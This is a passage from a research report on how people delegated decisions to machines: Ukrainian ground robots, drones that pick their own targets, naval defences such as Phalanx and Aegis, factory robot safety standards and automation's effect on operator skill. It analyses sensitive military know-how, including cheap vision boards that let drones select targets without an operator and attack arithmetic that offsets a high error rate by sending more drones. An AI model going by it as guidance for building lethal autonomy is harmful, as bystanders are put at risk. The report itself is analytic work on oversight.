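| May | 14,059 | 27 percent |
| June | 16,664 | 19 percent |
| July | 19,940 | 20 percent |
| August | 25,143 | 26 percent |
| October | 31,398 | 25 percent, over two months |

The number of missions more than quadrupled in nine months, but it is a poor guide to reliability. Units earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they log in the army's battlefield software, so they have a reason to report successes, and the total doesn't show how many attempts failed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions four in five robots never reach their destination. In one case, a soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33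 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were lost before a seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometre trip.

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 percent of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. Other brigades may differ, but if 2 percent held across the whole army, a month with 30,000 missions would include about 600 combat missions, far more than the three SWORDS robots ever attempted.

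In one of those combat missions, the Lowy Institute reports, a robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. It also reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near the town of Lyman in January 2026. That month the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot attacking a building with twelve anti-tank mines on board, roughly the job the Goliath was built for. In April, robots captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls this a milestone but warns against making too much of it. In July a sea drone carried a robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot rolled ashore and opened fire.

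The largest attack on record may have come in November. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian claims that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at once. Two supposedly carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank weapons each, and eight were meant to blow themselves up. The attack failed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, credits Russian drones with stopping it. He expects that a later attempt might get through because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

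The dates suggest that Ukraine did not wait for supply robots to prove reliable before trying armed ones. Its Khartiia brigade carried out the country's first fully robotic operation in late 2024, at about the time that the government was paying for its first ground robots. Most of the growth in supply work came afterwards. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Ukrainian units tried robots for both fighting and hauling at about the same time, and hauling grew faster because the robots were better at it. Bidochko finds that robots do best on repeatable missions with known routes and few decisions, such as supply, evacuation and minelaying. These missions are all predictable, but their stakes can be very high, as when a robot carries a wounded soldier.

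### How much the operators still control

RAND describes the robots as mostly remote-controlled. Any autonomous functions tend to cover specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. Bidochko likewise reports that most systems called autonomous follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles, while people make the important decisions. The head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, but he doesn't define the term, so the figure is only rough.

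Remote control is becoming harder to sustain. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres or more. Because the robots travel at 15 kilometres an hour or less, a single mission can require hours of unbroken contact, and Russian jamming, bad terrain or a severed cable can strand the vehicle. Each extra robot also usually needs an extra operator. Robots that could drive themselves would ease both problems.

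That has started to happen. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard regiment sent a robot nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used its cameras and sensors to recognise the terrain and detect obstacles. The regiment delegated driving to the robot but not firing. It said operators would have more attention to spare for mines and attack drones. Oversight will depend a good deal on whether they use it that way or each run more robots.

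### Descent and sequence

The evidence for each step in the supposed line from one machine to the next varies widely:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Goliath to Wheelbarrow | Similar tracks and a nickname, but no document showing that anyone copied the design |
| Wheelbarrow to TALON | The Wheelbarrow helped make robots standard in bomb disposal, but a shared design is undocumented |
| TALON to SWORDS | Same chassis and manufacturer, and a reported request from soldiers |
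| Police bomb robot to the Dallas attack | The same machine, with explosive attached to its arm |
| SWORDS to Ukraine's armed robots | Sequence only; Bidochko traces Ukraine's fleet to the problem of supplying the front |

Bomb disposal robots became weapons in two well-documented cases. In both, people facing gunfire or bombs gave a deadlier task to a machine they already had, and they kept control of its movements and weapon. Weapons that select their own targets developed separately, from machines such as mines and homing torpedoes.

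## How did weapons come to choose their own targets?

In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the anti-personnel mine an autonomous weapon because it explodes under whoever steps on it. The same article quotes a stricter definition from Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which resembles the Pentagon's but also requires the weapon to identify its target, something a mine barely does. Over some eighty years, engineers have automated the rest of the job piece by piece, starting with the timing of release.

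### Bombsights and homing torpedoes

American bombers in the Second World War carried the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer that worked out when to drop the bombs. A falling bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed, so the crew has to release it well short of the target. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to land, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and an aircraft flying at speed *v* must release it at a distance of

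*v* √(2*h*/*g*)

A bomb released from an aircraft flying at 7,000 metres and 100 metres per second falls for about 38 seconds and travels 3.8 kilometres forward. Releasing it one second late moves the impact by 100 metres.

The bombardier entered the altitude and airspeed and kept the crosshairs on the target through a telescope. The bombsight then calculated ground speed and drift, steered the aircraft through its autopilot and released the bombs. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, treats this as an early step in people's move out of the loop. By the 1991 Gulf War, according to a B-52 navigator, the computer opened the bomb doors and dropped the weapons. In both aircraft, though, people had chosen the target and delegated a calculation, a task on the machine's side of Fitts's list.

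Homing torpedoes took over part of the choice of target. In 1943 Germany introduced the T5, which steered towards the sound of propellers. The submarine's crew chose the convoy and the direction of the shot, and the torpedo followed whichever suitable noise it picked up. It could not distinguish German ships from Allied ones, so German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing in case it homed in on their own submarine. Allied escorts towed noisemakers to draw it away.

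The American Mark 24, an air-dropped torpedo of the same year, circled at a set depth until its underwater microphones picked up a submarine. The designers couldn't make it recognise friendly ships, so they protected ships on the surface by making it go back to circling if it rose above a depth of about 12 metres.

### Phalanx and Aegis

Missiles that skim the sea gave navies a reason to automate the decision to fire. Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radars that the US Navy put into service in 1980, can do the whole job in four steps:

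1. **Detect.** A search radar sweeps the air around the ship and picks up a moving object.
2. **Track.** Successive echoes give the object's position, speed and course.
3. **Classify.** The computer compares the speed and course with its settings. Something fast enough that is closing on the ship counts as a threat, whatever it is.
4. **Engage.** The gun turns and opens fire when the object comes within range. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them.

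In manual mode, Phalanx waits after the third step until a sailor presses the button to fire. In automatic mode it continues by itself, and the sailor who switched it on is on the loop.

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, coordinates the defence of a whole ship, including its long-range missiles. It follows the same four steps on a larger scale, and its classification also draws on the radio signals that aircraft send out to identify themselves. Singer lists four modes:

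| Aegis mode | What the computer does | Where the person sits |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Works with people to judge what to shoot and when | In the loop |
| Automatic special | Decides how to carry out priorities that people have set, such as bombers before fighters | On the loop |
| Automatic | Runs without the operators, who receive its data | On the loop |
| Casualty | Does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit | On the loop, with very little time to use it |

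People can override the system in every mode. The warship's captain can also give it more or less independence from hour to hour as the danger changes.

Either setting can end in disaster. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had left Phalanx on standby when two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the crew of USS *Vincennes* had Aegis in its least independent mode when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

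### Why missile defence came first

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. The ship has 83 seconds to detect, track, classify and destroy it. If the missile gets past the longer-range defences, a gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop it. A sailor who needs three seconds to read the screen and press a button uses most of that time. Against a missile three times as fast, the gun has less than two seconds, so requiring the sailor's approval would prevent it from firing in time.

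The targets also made the job easier. A missile has nobody aboard, and few harmless objects fly low and fast towards a warship. On the open sea there are usually few bystanders for stray bullets to hit. Failing to fire at a missile could lose the ship and kill much of the crew, while firing at a flock of birds wasted ammunition, so navies accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

Public opinion probably helped too. The journalist Noah Shachtman told Singer that people feel differently about "the counterpunch than the punch", and a gun that fires only at incoming missiles looks like self-defence.

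These conditions don't hold everywhere. In 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. Singer points out that engineers designed Aegis to fight Soviet bombers over the North Atlantic, but the *Vincennes* was using it in the Persian Gulf, where the sky was full of civilian aircraft. A land version of Phalanx, known as C-RAM, protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan from rockets and mortar shells. According to Singer, it did so without human command. Bullets that miss over a town can hit people below, so C-RAM fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air.

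In 2006 a Pentagon safety group discussed extending the distinction between objects and people from defense to attack. As Singer recounts, armed autonomous systems would have been allowed to destroy hostile weapons but not suspected combatants, so they could shoot at a tank but not at the people in it. The distinction works for missiles, which carry no one, but a tank normally has a crew, and a machine allowed to destroy tanks will kill them.

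### How the Predator became armed

The Predator, an American drone, began as a surveillance aircraft. It flew over Bosnia in 1995 and sent back video. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Air Force added a laser that could mark a target for a crewed aircraft's bombs. In February 2001, the Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from a Predator in Nevada, and in October the drone carried them into combat over Afghanistan.

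Each step in the Predator's move from surveillance to firing missiles made the next one easier. The laser that had marked targets for other aircraft could now guide the Predator's own missile. But the crew, at a ground station, still made the decision to fire. The pilot released the missile while a second operator held the laser on the target, and the missile steered towards the reflected light. If a child ran into view while the missile was in flight, the operator could swing the beam to empty ground, and the missile would follow it.

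Arming the Predator drone in 2001 greatly raised the stakes of its missions, but people still made every decision to use force. Officials were aware of the change as it happened. A week before the attacks of 11 September, President Bush's senior advisers were still discussing whether the CIA or the military should fly armed missions.

### When jamming cuts the radio link

A weapon that needs a person's approval depends on a connection to that person. In 2009 Singer noted that an enemy could defeat remotely operated weapons by cutting the connection, and that officers who disliked taking people out of the loop still wanted an exception for weapons that had lost contact. The war in Ukraine has made it routine for weapons to operate without a person's approval when the connection is cut.

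Both armies rely on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The video often breaks up near the target, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill. The Kyiv Independent describes a remedy called last-mile targeting, in which the pilot clicks on an object, such as a bunker or a soldier, while the video still works. The software then tracks the object and steers the drone towards it, even after the link fails. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a vision module for this at roughly $70.

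The pilot chooses the target and delegates only the last stretch of steering to software. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack, whereas a Predator crew can do so even with a missile in the air. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but a shell doesn't follow a moving person. The software may also switch from the chosen truck to the ambulance beside it. The pilot loses the video just as the software takes over, so no one sees the software's mistakes unless another drone is watching.

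*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes a race between Russia and Ukraine to rely less on human operators and get around jamming. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Ukraine's systems may work without direct control for a time but typically don't find, select and engage targets independently. Fibre-optic cable can snag, but it offers another way around jamming and leaves targeting decisions with the pilot.

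### Software that searches

Some weapons could search for targets long before this war. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar's transmissions, then dives into the radar. A parked truck doesn't transmit, so a drone has to find it with a camera and tell it apart from a school bus.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons, explains how cheap the equipment has become. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Russia's Kh-101 missile does this with a computer unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 1980s-era processor. A board the size of a credit card can now do the same, and can also hold a lock on a target that an operator has picked. A somewhat more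 expensive board, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify possible targets.

At that point a person only has to confirm. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing equipment makes it possible to drop this step, and they see a military reason to do so. If a person must confirm, hitting a moving target far behind the front requires satellites or a chain of radio relays to keep the operator connected. Without those, an attacker can hit only fixed targets with known coordinates.

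Their most worrying claim is that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. Suppose each drone has a 25 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing, and that the errors are independent. If Russia sends three, the chance that at least one attacks the right thing is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent

and the chance that at least one attacks the wrong thing is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58 percent.

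With ten drones, the second figure rises to 94 percent. Extra drones make up for errors for the attacker, but they put more bystanders at risk. Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake, in which case sending more helps the attacker less than this arithmetic suggests.

Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates some of the Russian steps. In June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first combat use of a Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system. That October Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that identifies and selects targets itself. Russia followed it in 2026 with the Geran-4, which detects and strikes targets on its own. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reserves the term "full autonomy" for a machine that receives a goal and works out everything else, including the route and the manner of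 attack. It says that nobody has fielded such a machine, although the V2U comes closest. A drone can fall well short of that standard and still choose whom or what it hits.

### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, made the first detailed claim that a weapon choosing its own targets had killed soldiers. At a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, he told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in 2024. He said the drones had orders to find and attack targets in the area, without video or any connection to an operator. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account.

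Piloted drones sent afterwards found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports two Russian soldiers, with the caution "if true". *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) refers to "at least two" combatants. All these accounts come from Kokhanovskyy, so the additional articles add no evidence.

His account is quite plausible, because the technology existed and he was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid. But he is building a 64-drone interceptor battery and wants the rules relaxed, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Nobody has published footage of the attack or the drones' records. The later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but without video of the attack we can't know how the software classified them, or whether it would have avoided attacking someone who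 was surrendering.

Ukraine's test may not have been the first. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that any drone had killed someone while operating autonomously. Ukraine did not repeat its test. One academic concluded from this that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, but the ban on autonomous final targeting would explain it equally well.

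### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

They gave several reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drones, which were a cheap type called Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that they said showed which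 kinds of target it was trained to attack.

In the investigators' reconstruction, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and the software then picked an object there, such as the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026).

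The three deaths are established, and the missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was flying the drones by radio. The reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two similar drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The rest of the account comes from Ukrainian officials, who had good reason to publicise the attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

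That description can mislead, because nothing in the evidence suggests that the software selected the three people. A person chose to send an explosive to a petrol station in a city, the software probably chose the tanks, and the people died because the drone flew into a wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and uses the case to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A pilot with a working video link might have seen people sheltering and turned away, but one willing to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station might equally have carried on.

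Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from the Crimean tests. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials maintained in October that people still decide on lethal force. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

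Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. "Autonomously guided" may refer only to navigation, since only some Russian designs also pick targets. The analyst Ivan Luzghin counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against the city in daylight over 48 hours. He argues that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range, calibrating cameras and collecting residents' footage of the damage. Luzghin infers this purpose from the pattern of attacks, though daylight does suit a camera.

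### The order of events

Navies delegated target selection early because a person was too slow or too far away to do it, and they did so before machines had a record of success at harmless work. Homing torpedoes were picking out ships 29 years before the Wheelbarrow robot dragged away a car bomb. Phalanx could shoot without approval in 1980, whereas the armed SWORDS robots that reached Iraq in 2007 could not choose a target. These dates contradict the popular view that machines started with harmless chores and progressed to the decision to kill.

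Software first helped attack drones in Ukraine to navigate, then to hold a target, and now helps them search for one, sometimes on the same airframe with a slightly better computer. The early tasks were easier than the later ones, but every drone carried a warhead from the start.

Each step has also left the people who launch the drones with less to review. A Predator crew watched the missile land. The pilot of a first-person-view drone may lose video of the last seconds, and whoever launched the drones at Bakhmut saw nothing until another aircraft flew over. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians who took apart the wreckage gave the most detailed account of what the Russian software was trained to attack.

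## How did oversight change as factories automated?

Navies let guns fire without human approval long before factories let robots work near people. Early factory robots repeated recorded movements behind a fence, and factories relied mostly on the fence to keep people safe. When factories removed it, engineers had to set numerical limits on how close a robot could come to a person and how hard it could push.

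### Unimate

In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work at a plant in Ewing Township, New Jersey. Unimate was a hydraulic arm that weighed about 1.8 tonnes with its base. It took red-hot castings, such as door handles, from a die-casting machine and lowered them into cooling liquid, and people further along the line trimmed them. The job was dangerous for people because the fumes could poison them and the machinery could take off a limb. As long as nobody stood near the robot, the stakes of its mistakes were low, since a dropped casting cost the company very little.

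To program the robot, someone moved its gripper to each position in turn and recorded the positions on a magnetic drum. The robot then replayed them. It could measure the position of its joints but could not detect a person, so it would have hit anyone in its way.

Oversight in that period consisted of a fence, a lock and a fixed program. The fence kept people out of the robot's reach, and a switch on the gate could stop the robot when someone opened it. During repairs, a mechanic could padlock the power off so that a colleague didn't restart the machine. Because the program never varied, a supervisor who had watched one cycle knew what the robot would do in the others. This arrangement required almost no attention, but it protected people only while they had no reason to go inside the fence.

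### The death of Robert Williams

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person known to have been killed by a robot. The plant had a five-storey automated store that used one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms to fetch parts. Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand because the system was giving wrong stock readings or, in another account, working too slowly. One of the vehicles came up behind him and crushed him. His colleagues found him half an hour later.

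His family sued Litton Industries, which had built the system. A jury found in 1983 that there had been too few safety measures and awarded $10 million, which rose to $15 million in January 1984. Litton settled without admitting negligence, then tried to recover its costs from Ford. It argued that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him enter without locking off the machine. Michigan's courts rejected the claim because Litton had already settled.

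*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates the main American robot safety standard, R15.06, to 1982, three years after Williams died. The dates alone don't establish that the death led to the standard.

A similar accident prompted a federal safety alert in December 1984. According to *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, a worker entered a robot's range to do maintenance and was pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole. The robot was unloading a die-casting machine, much as Unimate had. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* adds that the worker had 15 years' experience in die casting but had finished a week of robot training just three weeks earlier.

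Both men died doing something outside the robot's routine. OSHA notes that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when people are temporarily within the robot's reach. The robots had taken over the predictable work and left people with the tasks that required going inside the fence.

### Four ways to work without a fence

A fence gets in the way when a person and a robot need to handle the same part. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, dealt with this. The standard's 2011 edition listed four methods of collaboration but gave almost no detail on how to carry them out.

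| Method | What the robot does | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | Stands still while a person is in the shared space | Whether the arm has moved |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as a person steers it by hand | The arm's speed, and whether the person is still holding the control |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows as a person approaches, and stops if they come too close | The distance between them |
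| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but too gently to injure them | The force and pressure of the contact |

A monitored stop is the most like a fence, because the robot still moves only when the person is out of its workspace. Hand guiding resembles remote control at close range, because the person directs each movement. With the other two methods, the robot keeps working on its own while someone is nearby.

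Force limiting depends on knowing how much contact a body can take. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between a brief knock, which lets an arm or hand recoil, and clamping, which doesn't. The contact must stay below the point at which pressure starts to hurt. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* explains that this point is difficult to fix because it varies with the part of the body, the size of the contact surface, whether the pressure is brief or continuous, and apparently body mass.

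A robot's tool matters as much to safety as its arm. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes collision tests in which the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot drive tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle into soft materials, including lamb tissue and artificial skin. The tools penetrated deeply when collision detection was switched off. A robot that is harmless with a rubber gripper can therefore become dangerous when someone changes the tool.

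### How far away is far enough?

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a distance. The robot must be able to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it, so the minimum separation is

*S* = *h*(*t* + *b*) + *rt* + *d* + *m*

Here *h* is the person's speed, *r* the robot's speed, *t* the time the robot takes to react, *b* the time it takes to brake and *d* the distance it travels while braking. The margin *m* covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

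*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through an example for the UR10e, a common robot arm. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the value the specification assumes when nothing measures their actual speed. The arm moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 0.004 seconds and brakes in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres. Nearly all of *m* depends on the sensor, and leaving it out gives

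1.6 × 0.104 + 5 × 0.004 + 0.05 ≈ 0.24 metres

That distance is too optimistic for a real workplace. An arm that slows steadily from 5 metres per second to rest in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which raises the total to 44 centimetres. Suppose the floor scanner also takes a further 0.1 seconds to detect the person. Both the person and the robot keep moving during that delay, which adds (1.6 + 5) × 0.1 = 0.66 metres, more than half of the resulting 1.1-metre separation.

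Slowing the arm to 1 metre per second, with the same delay and braking time, cuts the distance to 48 centimetres. This is why robots slow down as people approach. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if anyone enters the inner field. When someone is in the outer field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the inner boundary. If the boundaries are at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, the robot runs at half speed when someone stands at 1.6 metres.

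The paper proposes using camera records of where workers stand to redraw these fields, then comparing the new layout with the old one on cost, cycle time and floor space. That could remove a lot of needless stopping. But records of an ordinary week are a poor guide to what happens when someone runs in to free a jammed part. At 3 metres per second instead of 1.6, that person would cover an extra 29 centimetres before the robot in the 1.1-metre example stopped.

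### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

The new edition makes the separation formula binding and requires installers of force-limited robots to measure contact forces and pressures. The limits for the 29 body regions are in an advisory annex, but the main text refers to them, so installers can't easily ignore them.

The revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". As Hartmann and colleagues explain, safety depends on the whole arrangement, not only the arm, which is consistent with the screwdriver and knife tests. The list of tasks that risk assessments must consider grew from 10 to 22 and now runs from commissioning to disposal, so it includes more of the irregular work that brings people within the robot's reach. Another new section requires an assessment of cyber threats, because an intruder who can change the settings can switch off the protection,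 a weakness that physical fences don't have.

Each relaxation of the fence requirement therefore came with a measurable condition, whether a standstill, a distance or a force. But robots began working beside people in the years after 2011, before the detailed limits arrived in 2016, and those limits entered the main standard only in 2025. Measurement still involves judgement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the installer relies on experience to choose which points on the robot to test. They also expect the extra work to raise costs even for simple installations, which may put some firms off collaborative robots where a fence would do.

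### Are robots without fences more dangerous?

Nobody has the figures to show properly how oversight changed as factories automated. NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, studied robots extensively in the 1980s, but only those that worked in isolation, such as in cages. Claims Journal (2019) reported the institute's complaint that injury records had no standard codes for robots, which made it hard to tell how often robots hurt people.

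The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related claims for workers' compensation between 2001 and 2020:

| Robot's surroundings | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caged | 150 | 13.9 percent |
| Uncaged | 336 | 31.2 percent |
| Could not be determined | 590 | 54.8 percent |

Uncaged robots appear in more than twice as many claims as caged ones, but 590 claims don't record whether the robot was caged, so the true share involving uncaged robots could be anywhere from 31 to 86 percent. Even with a complete count, calculating the risk would require knowing how many people worked near each kind of robot and for how long. Many of the injuries also had little to do with a moving robot arm. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as a back hurt while lifting parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips.

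The study classed 76 percent of claims as "collaborative". That category covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, so it includes far more than the robots sold for working beside people.

Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped, but without a count of workers or robots, they can't rule out that claims also fell because fewer people worked near the machines.

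*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 severe accidents in the United States between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mostly severed fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly broke legs and feet. Stationary robots may or may not have fences, so these figures can't be used to compare fenced and unfenced robots. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, but it also lacks the hours of exposure needed for that comparison.

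### Bainbridge's argument

A robot arm can usually stop at any moment without harm, and all of these safety methods rely on that. A chemical plant or an aircraft in flight often can't, so a person has to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this person worse at the job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about plants that run continuous processes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

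1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and the operator keeps whatever they couldn't work out how to automate.
2. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target.
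4. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one up, but someone responding to an alarm has to act without it.
5. Automation tends to fail when something unusual is happening, so the person taking over needs more skill than average.

When factories automate routine tasks, operators get less practice but still have to handle the tasks that need it most. If a plant has 200 disturbances a year and 190 are routine, automating the routine ones leaves the operator with ten difficult disturbances and a twentieth of the practice.

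Two further problems make matters worse. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator may receive the problem late. And if a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. (People are also poor at watching for rare events, a subject with its own experiments.)

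Bainbridge's most important observation for the order of delegation is that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and bring those skills with them, but their successors won't have them. Supervision can therefore look easier in the early years than it will be later, even if the machine doesn't change.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short spell of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously instead of degrading gracefully. Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes this further, arguing that training, procedures and automation would seldom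 work if people didn't adapt them, and that engineers are wrong to treat human variability only as a source of error. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, and this can be hard to justify to managers who bought the systems to save on staff.

The argument has less force where a process can be shut down cheaply and safely. Bainbridge recommends doing this automatically, so nobody needs to take over in a hurry. Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks, because the studies behind the example of the swinging process compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They show that experience matters, but not how quickly an expert loses skill. Some research in the paper also points the other way. Pilots reported planning less under autopilot in abnormal weather and similar conditions, but more when the aircraft had an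 emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields three decades later and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Its evidence is case studies, which can show that a problem persists but not how common it is.

### Do people lose the skill?

Pilots are a good test because autopilots took over much of their routine flying long ago. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental side of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a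 map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports half of premise 3, because Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade and only the mental kind clearly had.

Doctors who use AI may lose skill much sooner. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared bowel examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

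A fall of six percentage points within months is alarming if the software caused it, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors search, which may depend on attention as much as on skill. A doctor used to an on-screen prompt might look less carefully without it and recover after a week of working unaided.

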